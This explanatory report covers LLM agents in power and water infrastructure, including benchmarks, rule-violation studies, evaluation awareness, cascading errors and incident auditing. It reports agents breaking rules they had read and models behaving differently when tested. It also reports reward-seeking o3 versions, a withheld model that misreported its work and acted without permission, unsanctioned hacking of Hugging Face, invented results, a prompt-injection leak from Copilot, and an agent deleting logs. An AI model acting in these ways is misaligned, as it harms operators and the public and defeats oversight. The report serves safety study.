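PowerAgentBench, a pair of benchmarks from June 2026, tests LLM agents on the work of grid engineers. The first, *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti et al., 2026), uses a simulated grid with 39 buses, the junctions that connect lines, generators and customers. Agents must find the 20 most severe of 1,035 possible double outages but can simulate only 80. GPT-5.5, the best of the four LLMs tested, found 30% of the 20 on average. A simple program that picked the most heavily loaded connections found 52%.

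An engineer who relied on GPT-5.5's list would have missed 14 of the 20 worst cases. Mylonas and colleagues are particularly worried about "false-safe" conclusions, in which an agent treats a dangerous grid as secure without calculations to support that. In this test, though, GPT-5.5 backed every case it reported with a simulation, so it failed because it lacked skill. None of the LLM agents tried to make the grid safer by changing the generators' output, although they had a tool for it.

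*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing restraint. Agents had to repair a faulty computer model of a solar plant and were allowed to change only four of its settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten of their runs, and Haiku 4.5 in nine. Any other edit would have earned no credit, even if it improved the results, because a grid operator would not accept such a repair. But the test software also blocked those edits, so the scores don't show whether the agents would have broken the rule if they could.

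*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) contains 41 types of engineering task. Because a persuasive explanation can accompany an unsafe setting, a program checks each answer by recalculating the physics and comparing the results with the limits. An agent with access to the computer's files could find that program and test its answers against it, which would spoil the benchmark. Trashchenkov therefore keeps the program out of the agent's reach and does not count a written instruction to leave it alone as a safeguard.

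Agents can also break physical limits because they trust faulty records. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) simulated a local grid whose records contained wiring errors, with no outside check on the agents. Claude Haiku 5.5 caused voltage violations in 4 of 23 unsafe requests, Sonnet 5.5 in 1 and Opus 5.5 in none.

The best evidence from physical equipment comes from a South Korean test plant that dries air for industrial use. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let LLM agents change the plant's setpoints, and the agents brought the controlled variable into its target range in 12 of 14 live runs. But separate software checked each command before it reached the controller. It refused commands that used a setpoint not on the permitted list, set a value outside the permitted range, or changed a setpoint by too much or too often.

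The 86% success rate therefore measures the agents and the checking software together. A run could reach its target even if the software had rejected some commands, so the figure does not measure whether the agents would have stayed within the limits without the software. There were also few runs, and the plant was a research installation.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces the department's Stormbreaker testbed, which could help answer such questions by testing LLMs and agents in simulated power systems and operational technology (OT) environments. Users can change one component at a time, such as the prompt or the available tools, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the agent fails. Standard benchmarks usually change only the model, so a utility that adds a tool to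 a well-tested agent can't rely on the old score. The announcement gives no failure rates.

### Rules that agents read and then break

Much better data are available for office work on how often agents break rules without an attacker. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) tested 12 open models in simulated organisations, including a manufacturer and a regional health system. In each of 97 scenarios, the agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule, for example by stopping another team's running job or deleting records under a legal hold. The tools allowed the forbidden action, and nobody was available to grant an exception. The correct response was to do what the rules allowed, then stop and report.

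The researchers varied where the rule appeared. They also ran each task with and without "persistence", which meant telling the agent to see the task through and sending it back to work if it stopped early. Average violation rates were:

| Where the rule appeared | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

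The agents rarely broke a rule because they had overlooked it. With persistence, 98.3% of the violations of document rules came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In a sample of these violations, the agent had written down the rule in its reasoning before acting in 89% of cases. Agents most often broke the rules by using an emergency procedure whose conditions did not apply.

These results should worry utilities, which keep many of their rules in operating manuals. If the manual forbids lowering the tank's water level on summer evenings, an agent that has read the manual may still do it to finish a job. Judging by the table, repeating the most important rules in the agent's instructions should help a lot. A rate of 8.5% is still far too high for an agent that controls equipment, so the utility should remove the agent's permission to take forbidden actions wherever it can.

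The rates overstate how often agents would break rules in daily use, because Lee and colleagues made every task impossible to complete properly, while most maintenance orders can be completed within the rules. The average also combines very different rates for individual models. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%, so the choice of model may matter more than any wording.

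Pressure to meet performance targets can also lead agents to violate constraints. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested 12 leading models under such pressure and found violation rates from 0.0% to 62.8%, with most models at 25% or more. Some models later judged their own actions unethical, so a model that can recognise a violation may still commit one.

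### Behaviour that changes under test

Before a utility takes over a new pump, the supplier usually has to show in an acceptance test that the pump meets the agreed specification. The test is informative because a pump cannot detect that it is being tested. An LLM-based agent may be able to recognise a test from clues such as invented names in a practice database or a task that looks like an exam question. The agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations to get good results.

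*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigated one way that agents can come to pursue goals in unintended ways. During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores an LLM's answers. The LLM may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it expects the grader to reward. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

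To tell them apart, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The team did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training:

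| Version of o3 | Promise broken when grader rewards completion | Promise broken when grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

During training, the effect of the model's belief about what the grader preferred grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version looks better than the early one when it expects the grader to reward honesty, and much worse when it doesn't. An acceptance test that led the model to expect a reward for honesty would therefore have favoured the late version, which is the more dangerous of the two.

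Neither version had received safety training, so the figures don't apply to a product that a utility could buy. The experiments also concern coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues caution that a model may behave differently elsewhere. Still, they expect the problem to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning, because working out what a grader rewards is useful in almost any training task.

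Two months later, OpenAI decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model completed difficult tasks without help more often than earlier OpenAI models. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

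The decision is partly encouraging, because testing caught the problem before release. It also means a utility can't assume a newer version of its agent's model will be at least as safe as the old one. If a supplier updates the model, the utility should repeat the acceptance test, as it would after replacing a pump.

Even a fair test can miss rare failures. If an agent completes 300 test tasks without breaking a rule, the utility can be 95% confident that its true rate of violations is below about 1%. An agent that performs 20 tasks a day could still break a rule about once every five days. This estimate also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in service as it did in the test.

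A utility can partly check that assumption by running the same tasks twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once disguised as routine work, and comparing the number of violations. A large difference would be a reason to reject the agent, while a small one would be weaker evidence for accepting it, because the agent might have recognised both runs as tests. The agencies recommend varying the timing of evaluations and whether other agents are present, which makes tests harder to recognise.

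A utility can also give the agent live plant data but disconnect its commands from the equipment. This works well for an agent that only makes recommendations. An agent meant to control the pumps may detect that it is disconnected, because the tank level won't respond to its commands. The utility then has to grant real control in small steps, starting where a mistake would do little harm, and watch for changes in the agent's behavior at each step. The agencies recommend phased deployment for agents in general.

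None of this applies to the station's demand model, which forecasts from temperatures and past consumption. Those inputs don't indicate whether engineers are testing it. Its accuracy may still drop in service, but only because conditions have changed.

### Specification errors or a new kind of risk

One view is that these are all ordinary specification errors. The pumping agent breached its limit because the penalty was too low, and a conventional optimiser with the same formula would have breached it too. In the Brussels simulations, the wording of the problem affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm did. On this view, engineers need better objectives, firm limits and thorough testing, and they already know how to provide them.

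That account fits controllers with a fixed objective, because anyone can read the formula and correct it, but it fits LLM agents less well. In *Unfinished-Bench*, the rules were clear and the agents had read them, so rewriting them would have changed little. The two late copies of o3 received the same task but behaved very differently because of what they had learned about the grader.

Capable agents can also pursue a goal by methods that its designers would not think to forbid. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions while testing the cyber skills of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Models tried to create fake online identities and slip malicious code into an open-source project. After OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI paused some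 of its training for two weeks to tighten controls.

In many cases, the behavior probably still comes from a specification error, made earlier when a developer more reliably rewarded the model for finishing tasks than for following rules. Knowing this doesn't help the utility much. It can correct a penalty in its own pumping agent within an afternoon, but it can't inspect or repeat the training of an LLM it buys.

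The evidence does not show that more capable models always behave worse. In Xia's test, Opus 5.5 caused no violations, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 caused four. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found this model more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to respect safety restrictions, although its visible reasoning was harder to monitor. Capability mainly increases the number of ways an agent can reach its goal. A utility can treat a fixed-objective controller as an ordinary engineering problem. For an LLM agent, it should assume that some instructions will fail and put the most important limits where the agent can't override them.

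## Errors that spread between connected systems

A limit that an agent can't override still depends on other systems, such as the sensor that measures the tank level and the program that compares the reading with the limit. When systems send each other data or commands, an error in one can cause errors in others. Engineers call this a cascading failure. In a common-cause failure, a single fault affects several systems at once, sometimes including those meant to check each other.

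### When one agent's output becomes another's input

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a system in which planning, retrieval and execution agents hand each other tasks without strong checks. A small flaw in their coordination makes them replan repeatedly and pass on vague subtasks. Messages and tool calls multiply until computing resources run short and some steps fail. Agents then invent results, which the next agents accept as true. In this state, one agent picks a malicious or misconfigured outside tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system and exploits the agents' trust in each other to reach sensitive data.

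The water utility might use three such agents to prepare the pumping station for a hot day. The planning agent asks for the highest recent daily demand. The retrieval agent's query fails, and the agent returns an invented figure of 4,900 cubic metres when the true one is 5,400. The execution agent then proposes a setpoint "based on recent maximum demand of 4,900 cubic metres". To the operator, the invented figure looks like a measurement. The missing 500 cubic metres equal 1.25 metres of water in the tank.

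*From Spark to Fire* (2026) distinguishes between an agent that repeats a false statement and one that uses it as a premise. The second is more dangerous because the false statement may no longer appear in the result. For example, an operator at a pumping station might see only a setpoint, not the statement it was based on.

A false statement can also gain apparent evidence as it passes between agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. A Claude Sonnet agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a fitting name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it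 did not exist. Using models from different companies did not prevent the mistake.

The damage an error does depends heavily on how many agents receive it. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, inserted factual errors into the material that teams of LLM agents used to answer questions. They tested three Qwen models and six ways of organising a team. When every agent that read the shared material received the error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared.

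A utility should take particular care with data that all its agents use, such as the historian and the equipment register. It should also add extra checks to the first step of a task. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a planner, an executor and a critic in which a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few earlier errors.

One recommendation is for agents to exchange forms with fixed fields instead of free text. At a pumping station, for example, the form could require a reference showing which query to the historian, the database of past plant readings, produced the demand figure. If the query failed, the field would be empty and the process would stop. An agent could still invent a reference, so ordinary software should look up the reference before passing the form on.

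### Replanning until the system runs short

Repeated replanning can quickly overload a system. If an agent replaces each failed subtask with two new ones, and those fail too, one subtask becomes 1,024 after ten rounds. If each subtask queries the historian five times, the last round alone produces 5,120 queries. The operators' screens may use the same historian, so the charts could freeze when operators need to see what is going wrong.

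A limit of three rounds would stop the growth at eight subtasks. The Australian guidance recommends limiting how fast agents can use resources and interrupting long-running tasks. A plant can also give agents a separate copy of the historian, so that the operators' screens keep working if the agents overload their copy.

### Feedback through the plant

Agents can affect each other without exchanging messages, because one agent's decision can change the plant measurements that another agent uses. Suppose the low-level trip cuts off the town for three hours on Monday evening, when people would have used 400 cubic metres an hour. The flow meter correctly records that no water left the tank. But the demand model uses the previous day's total as an input, so on Tuesday that input understates Monday's demand by 1,200 cubic metres.

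If the model carries half of this shortfall into its forecast, Tuesday's forecast is 600 cubic metres too low. The cost-cutting software may then plan for a tank level up to 1.5 metres too low, which makes another cut more likely. In the worst case, all of the missing reserve becomes undelivered water, and the shortfalls on successive days are 1,200, 600, 300 and so on, adding up to 2,400 cubic metres, twice the original shortfall.

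The gain of a loop is the fraction of an error that returns after one pass around it. If the gain g is below 1, the errors add up to 1 ÷ (1 − g) times the original, which is 2 times for a gain of 0.5 and 10 times for a gain of 0.9. If the gain is above 1, each error is larger than the last until something stops the process. The utility could break this loop by leaving out hours when the trip had closed the outlet.

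### Processes that cannot wait

A pumping station has to keep working while people look for the error, whereas a company that finds a suspicious invoice can leave it until Monday. If the utility stopped the pumps to investigate during an evening peak, with demand at 400 cubic metres an hour, the tank level would fall by a metre an hour.

Systems are tightly coupled when there is little time or spare capacity between them, so a fault in one soon affects the next. The tank loosens the coupling between the pumps and the town. With the pumps at full power and demand at 400 cubic metres an hour, the tank takes eight hours to fall from 4.0 metres to the trip level, but only 2 hours and 24 minutes from 2.6 metres. The cost-cutting software therefore also leaves people less time to correct its errors. Electricity grids usually have far less slack, because supply must match demand almost continuously.

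Fast automation makes this worse if people have to approve its decisions. Agents can send a hundred proposals in a minute, but an operator who spends two minutes on each needs more than three hours to check them.

### The same model at many sites

Many separate forecasts are safer than one shared forecast because their errors partly cancel out. Suppose a regional reservoir supplies 40 stations, and each station's forecast is typically wrong by 20 cubic metres an hour. If the errors are independent, the total forecast is typically wrong by 20 × √40, or about 126 cubic metres an hour. If all 40 stations run the same model and it makes the same error everywhere, the total is typically wrong by 20 × 40, or 800 cubic metres an hour.

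Identical systems may also ask for help at the same time. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark. It affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. A spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion.

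Some of the stopped cars blocked others, according to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a technology law centre. Freeing one car could require moving another first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

A water company could face a similar queue. Suppose one operator oversees 40 stations, and a heatwave causes them all to request a decision at 17:00. If each decision takes two minutes, the last station gets its answer at 18:20. If every tank stands at 2.3 metres at 17:00 and is falling by 0.25 metres an hour, the trips operate at 18:12, before the operator has reached the last four stations. The company could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a safe setting for stations that receive no answer.

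### Why two checks may be little better than one

Suppose two checks each miss 1 error in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error only 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose a tenth of the misses have a common cause, such as a faulty sensor that both checks rely on. Reliability engineers often calculate the combined miss rate like this, where p is the miss rate of each check and β is the share of misses with a common cause:

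combined miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the common cause contributes 0.001 and the independent misses 0.000081. Together the checks miss about 1 error in 900, so a modest overlap makes them roughly eleven times worse. Adding a third check that shares the same cause gives these results:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two checks miss | Three checks miss |
|---|---|---|
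| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 | 1 in 200 |

With a 10% overlap in what the checks miss, a third check adds almost no protection. Two checks together would miss about 1 in 1,900 errors if each check's miss rate were halved, but only 1 in 5,050 if the overlap were cut to 1% and the individual miss rates stayed the same.

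The Australian guidance recommends redundant agents that validate each other's outputs. This is worth doing, but different LLMs often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 LLMs in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A utility that treats agreement between two models as confirmation would accept those shared wrong answers.

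### A safety check that shares the agent's evidence

Xia also used the simulated grid to measure how much a shared source of evidence can weaken a safety check. The grid had 123 buses and 26 solar installations. Operators had limited the solar output, and each request was to raise the limit, which increases the voltage nearby. A request was unsafe if it would push the voltage anywhere more than 5% above nominal. Before approving a request, a program called a gate used a digital model of the grid to calculate its effect. The gate used the same estimate of the grid's condition and the same equipment records as the agent.

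The gate approved 3% of unsafe requests when its evidence was sound, but 95% when an adversary had corrupted part of that evidence. The calculation still worked, but the corrupted evidence misrepresented the actual grid.

Stricter limits blocked more unsafe requests, but they also made the gate reject safe ones. With a safety margin of 0.5%, the gate still approved 71% of unsafe requests under attack, and it rejected 51% of safe ones when there was no attack. A margin of 1% cut unsafe approvals to 22%, but the gate then rejected every safe request.

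Xia proposes a gate that collects its own evidence. It reads four smart meters where the change should have the most effect, adds the predicted voltage rise to each reading, and rejects the request if any result exceeds the limit. Otherwise, it tries a quarter or half of the change and compares the grid's response with the prediction. The gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under the same attack. In normal conditions, it also rejected 22% of safe requests, all of them within 1% of the limit.

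New evidence has to be able to override the old. With the same target for false rejections, the gate approved 8% of unsafe requests when it used the four meter readings directly and 32% when the operator's software blended them into its general estimate. The new evidence can also depend partly on the old. When the wiring records were wrong, the new gate still approved 12% of unsafe requests, partly because it used those records to interpret the meters. When an adversary tailored the attack to the new gate, it approved 20%.

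LLM agents with access to the meters did better than the original gate. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 usually read the meters without being told to, and under attack their decisions caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests. But when given a note that verification was unnecessary, Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. When the agents could use the new gate as a tool, Haiku did so in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations, because the gate itself missed the errors that caused nearly all the remaining ones.

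These figures come from one simulated grid, and every request was close to the voltage limit, so they don't measure how often real checks fail. They are still a reason for an operator to ask where a check gets its data. At the pumping station, a level sensor that reads 0.8 metres too high would give the same wrong reading to the cost-cutting software and to any program that checks its proposals against that sensor. The low-level trip would still work because it has its own sensor.

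### Analysing interactions with STPA

The Australian guidance recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for finding such problems before they happen. The method builds on an accident model by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), older methods such as fault trees concentrate on broken components, while STPA covers unsafe interactions and inadequate control. The utility could apply STPA's four steps to one control action, raising the tank's setpoint from 2.6 to 4.0 metres before the evening peak.

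The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, in this case injuries to staff and a town without water. They then name the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as a water level below 2.0 metres. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that reversing a hazard gives a constraint, here that the level must not fall below 2.0 metres.

Next they draw the control structure, which shows how commands pass from the AI software through the operator and the PLC to the pumps, and how sensor readings come back. The diagram must also include the scheduling program, which can change the same setpoint.

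In the third step, the analysts ask how the control action could be unsafe. Suppose that demand is 200 cubic metres an hour during the day and 400 from 17:00 to 20:00:

| How the action goes wrong | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody raises the setpoint | The level is still 2.6 metres at 17:00 | The trip cuts off the town at 19:24 |
| Someone raises it in the wrong circumstances | Technicians have the inlet valve open | The pumps start and may injure them |
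| Someone raises it too late | The change comes at 16:30 | The trip cuts off the town at 19:54 |
| Something ends it too soon | The setpoint goes up at 11:00 and back down at 14:00 | The level is 2.6 metres again by 15:30 |

Finally, they work out how each case could happen. The demand forecast might be too low because of Monday's supply cut, or the operator might still be working through proposals from other stations. The scheduling program might lower the setpoint for an inspection just after the operator raised it. None of these scenarios requires a component to break, so a review that covered only component failures could miss them all.

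The analysis should lead to specific requirements. For example, the utility could bar the scheduling program from lowering the setpoint after noon and have a separate program raise an alarm if the PLC's setpoint is below 4.0 metres at 12:15.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reports that, in non-AI systems, STPA has found hazards that less structured methods missed. Its use on advanced AI is recent. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) demonstrates the four steps on an LLM agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. The method takes a lot of work and doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is. A utility could start with the few control actions that can cut off the supply or injure someone.

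### Cascades in real infrastructure

Most measurements of how errors spread between AI agents come from question-answering tests and simulations. The San Francisco traffic jam is the clearest real case involving AI in infrastructure, but a power cut started it, and Waymo describes a lack of timely replies rather than a wrong decision by the cars' software.

A series of outages in the United States in November 2026 led to much speculation about AI. On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide for more than four hours after instability spread to 17 of its 22 en route control centres. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the FAA's network contractor, L3Harris, blames two incompatible types of router, which flooded the network with messages. The FAA counted roughly 1,000 connection attempts every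 four to five seconds. The maker of one type says it worked as the installer had configured it. The overload spread much as it does among the replanning agents in the Australian scenario, but nobody has shown that AI was involved.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he believed AI was behind the outages, citing an industry contact he would not name. *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that the FAA, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase all gave other explanations, and that Microsoft ruled out AI agents. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer interviewed in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), called the outages a decades-old kind of cascading failure.

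AI may have contributed indirectly to outages. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a newspaper report in which sources at banks and the National Security Agency blamed the outages on hurried software updates. AI models had found so many security holes that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle. The report is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources. If it is right, AI caused outages by leading people to change old systems faster, even though no AI system malfunctioned.

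## Why it is hard to establish what an AI system did

After the November outages, a cabinet secretary, several companies and unnamed bank staff gave conflicting accounts of whether AI was involved. A utility can face the same uncertainty over a single empty tank. Investigators need to establish what happened, what caused it, who authorised it, and whether it would happen again. A good audit trail lets outsiders answer these questions without relying on anyone's memory. AI systems make such a trail harder to produce and interpret.

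### Four questions about one payment

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a group of planning, retrieval and execution agents that each make some of the decisions in approving payments. When a payment goes wrong, the company struggles to tell which component or design choice caused the error, to explain the outcome, or to show that it complied with the rules.

Suppose a water utility uses separate AI agents for planning, retrieval and execution, and pays a chemical supplier $48,000 for an invoice of $4,800. The planning agent asked for all invoices due that week. The retrieval agent misread a poor scan and returned $48,000 as the amount. The execution agent paid it because it was below the agent's $50,000 limit.

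The bank statement shows what happened, but the cause is harder to identify. The utility would have kept its money if the retrieval agent had read the scan correctly, if the planning agent had asked for a comparison with the purchase order, or if the limit had been $10,000. Each agent's log shows a completed step and no error. A finance manager once approved the limit, but nobody approved this payment. If staff give the retrieval agent the same scan again, it may well read 4,800, so they cannot tell how often to expect the mistake.

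### What obstructs an investigation

Often no system has recorded the important step. Agents act through tools, and the agencies warn that monitoring of an agent may not cover the tools it uses. If a payment tool sends a payment twice after a network fault, the agent's log will show only one request. At the pumping station, the maintenance agent's log would end with an order to inspect the inlet valve. The setpoint change that followed would appear only in the scheduling program's log, if that program keeps one.

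Even when every component keeps a log, it can be hard to put the entries in order because the clocks may disagree. Suppose the AI server records a proposal at 16:10:30 and the PLC records a setpoint change at 16:10:05. The proposal seems to have come too late to cause the change. But if the PLC's clock is 40 seconds slow, the change happened at 16:10:45, after the proposal. The agencies recommend a single audit log for all exchanges between agents, which helps only if the clocks agree.

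Agents' logs are also very large and repetitive. Many agents send the LLM the whole history of a task at every step. If each step adds 2,000 words, a 50-step task sends 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) words, or 2.55 million, of which 100,000 are new. A log that stores each new passage once and lists which passages the LLM received at each step would hold the same information in about 4% of the space.

An agent may act differently on an identical prompt, so repeating a task may not reveal why it made a mistake. The agencies attribute this variation to randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding text and changes in the agent's environment. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in one run out of 20. Ten repeats will all be free of that mistake about 60% of the time, since 0.95 to the tenth power is about 0.60. An investigator needs 59 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at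 least once.

A harmful action can also look routine because the log records it under a trusted name, which delayed detection in the agencies' procurement scenario. The same can happen without an attacker if an agent works under an employee's login. CISA therefore advises operators to give AI its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. That separates the AI's actions from the staff's, but the log still won't show who prompted the AI to act.

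Agents could also damage the log itself, as the patching agent did when it deleted the firewall records. The Australian guidance recommends running agents where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

### One low-tank event, reconstructed twice

Suppose the utility adds an LLM agent that reads the pumping station's procedures, runs the demand model and proposes setpoints for an operator to approve. On a hot Wednesday in July, the low-level trip cuts off the town. The control system's ordinary logs contain these entries:

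| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Account "control-room" changes the level setpoint from 4.0 to 2.6 metres |
| 14:48 | Level reaches 2.6 metres; pumps start |
| 17:00 | Outflow rises from 200 to 400 m³/h; pumps go to full power |
| 19:24 | Level reaches 2.0 metres; the trip closes the outlet |

The physical cause is clear. The pumps and the trip worked, and the tank would have lasted the evening at its usual 4.0 metres, but the setpoint had been lowered to 2.6 metres. The investigators can't tell whether a person or the AI chose that level, because all the operators share the "control-room" account, and the software that passes approved proposals to the PLC uses it too. They also have no record of the reason.

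A fuller record adds what happened before the change:

| Time | Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 11:41:07 | Model versions | LLM release of 2 July; demand model version 14 |
| 11:41:09 | Inputs | Yesterday's demand, 5,200 m³; forecast high, 24 °C, from a file dated Saturday |
| 11:41:15 | Retrieved document | Summer operating procedure, revision 3 |
| 11:41:22 | Tool call | Demand model returns 310 m³/h for 17:00 to 20:00 |
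| 11:41:40 | Proposal | Setpoint of 2.6 metres from 12:00, because "evening demand is low" |
| 11:41:41 | Permission decision | Agent may propose setpoints; an operator must approve |
| 11:58:30 | Human approval | Operator 7 approves, six seconds after opening the proposal |
| 12:00:00 | Tool call | PLC accepts 2.6 metres |

The AI proposed the setpoint and a named operator approved it, so the agent stayed within its authorised scope. With demand at 310 cubic metres an hour, the tank would have held about 2.5 metres at 20:00, and the plan would have been safe. The investigators can also see that the weather file was four days old, when Wednesday's forecast was actually 33 °C, and that the agent had read an outdated procedure. Revision 4, in force since June, requires at least 3.5 metres at 17:00 on summer weekdays.

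They can now test how much each mistake mattered. The demand model is a fixed formula, so one run is enough: with 33 °C, version 14 returns 391 cubic metres an hour, which would have taken the level below 2.0 metres before 20:00. The LLM's output varies, so they run it 20 times with each combination of inputs. The results might look like this:

| Temperature given | Procedure given | Proposals of 2.6 metres or lower |
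|---|---|---|
| 24 °C | Revision 3 | 18 of 20 |
| 33 °C | Revision 3 | 3 of 20 |
| 24 °C | Revision 4 | 1 of 20 |
| 33 °C | Revision 4 | 0 of 20 |

Correcting either mistake would probably have prevented the shortage. If a report named only the old weather file as the cause, the old procedure would remain in place and could contribute to another shortage.

This record still leaves several things uncertain. The system made twenty good proposals when given the right inputs, but its true failure rate with such inputs could still be as high as about 14%, which would mean one bad proposal a week if it makes one a day. The document search tool does not log how it ranks results, so nobody knows why it returned revision 3. The six seconds suggest that the operator barely read the proposal, but a practised operator might not need longer.

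The record also doesn't show how responsibility should be divided. The operator approved the change, but the screen may have shown only the setpoint and the saving. Somebody left revision 3 in the document store, and the supplier built an agent that accepts a four-day-old forecast. CISA recommends defining the roles of data owners, developers and users in advance, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. Without defined roles, the operator is likely to get most of the blame, because the log names only the operator.

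Investigators should check whether the AI agent's log is complete. They can compare the setpoint commands in the log with those the programmable logic controller (PLC) received. A command that appears only in the PLC's records came from another source or from a tool that the log does not cover.

### What investigators need from developers

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator needs for this kind of work and divides the possible causes into three groups. System factors are features of the agent, such as its training data or the code around the model. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information in a particular case, such as the outdated procedure. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, such as overlooking the date on the weather file. The term "cognitive error" does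 not imply that an agent thinks like a person.

To find these causes, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about its tools. A user's prompt mainly helps identify contextual factors, and a list of changes to the model mainly helps identify system factors. The model's reasoning, its outputs, and the log's timestamps and identifiers can help identify causes in all three groups.

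Ezell and colleagues want logs for each component as well as for the model. For tools, they want developers to record any errors, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after use. At the pumping station, these logs would include the list of documents in the store at 11:41, which might explain why revision 3 appeared.

To repeat the event, investigators also need the same model version and settings, and sometimes access to the model's internal workings. A utility that rents an LLM over the internet may not have any of these. If the supplier has withdrawn the release of 2 July, the utility cannot produce the table of 20 runs.

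The logs may also no longer exist. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements under which the companies store nothing unless the law requires it. A utility that takes six weeks to notice a problem should therefore keep its own logs rather than rely on the developer's. CISA advises operators to write audit capabilities into their contracts with cloud providers.

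An incident involving Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, shows how little outsiders can establish without this material. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the fault. But the public notices do not describe how Copilot's defences worked or how the model handled the email, so Ezell and colleagues could list possible causes from each of their three groups but could not determine how much each contributed.

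Outsiders can find out far more when they have more access, but it takes a lot of effort. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI gave access to two independent research groups. Redwood Research received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and unusually generous access to models for analysing them. METR (2026) had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but went back twice, the second time to get a more comprehensive set of transcripts after pointing out gaps in the earlier one. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still left some matters undisclosed. Few water companies could get that much cooperation from a supplier.

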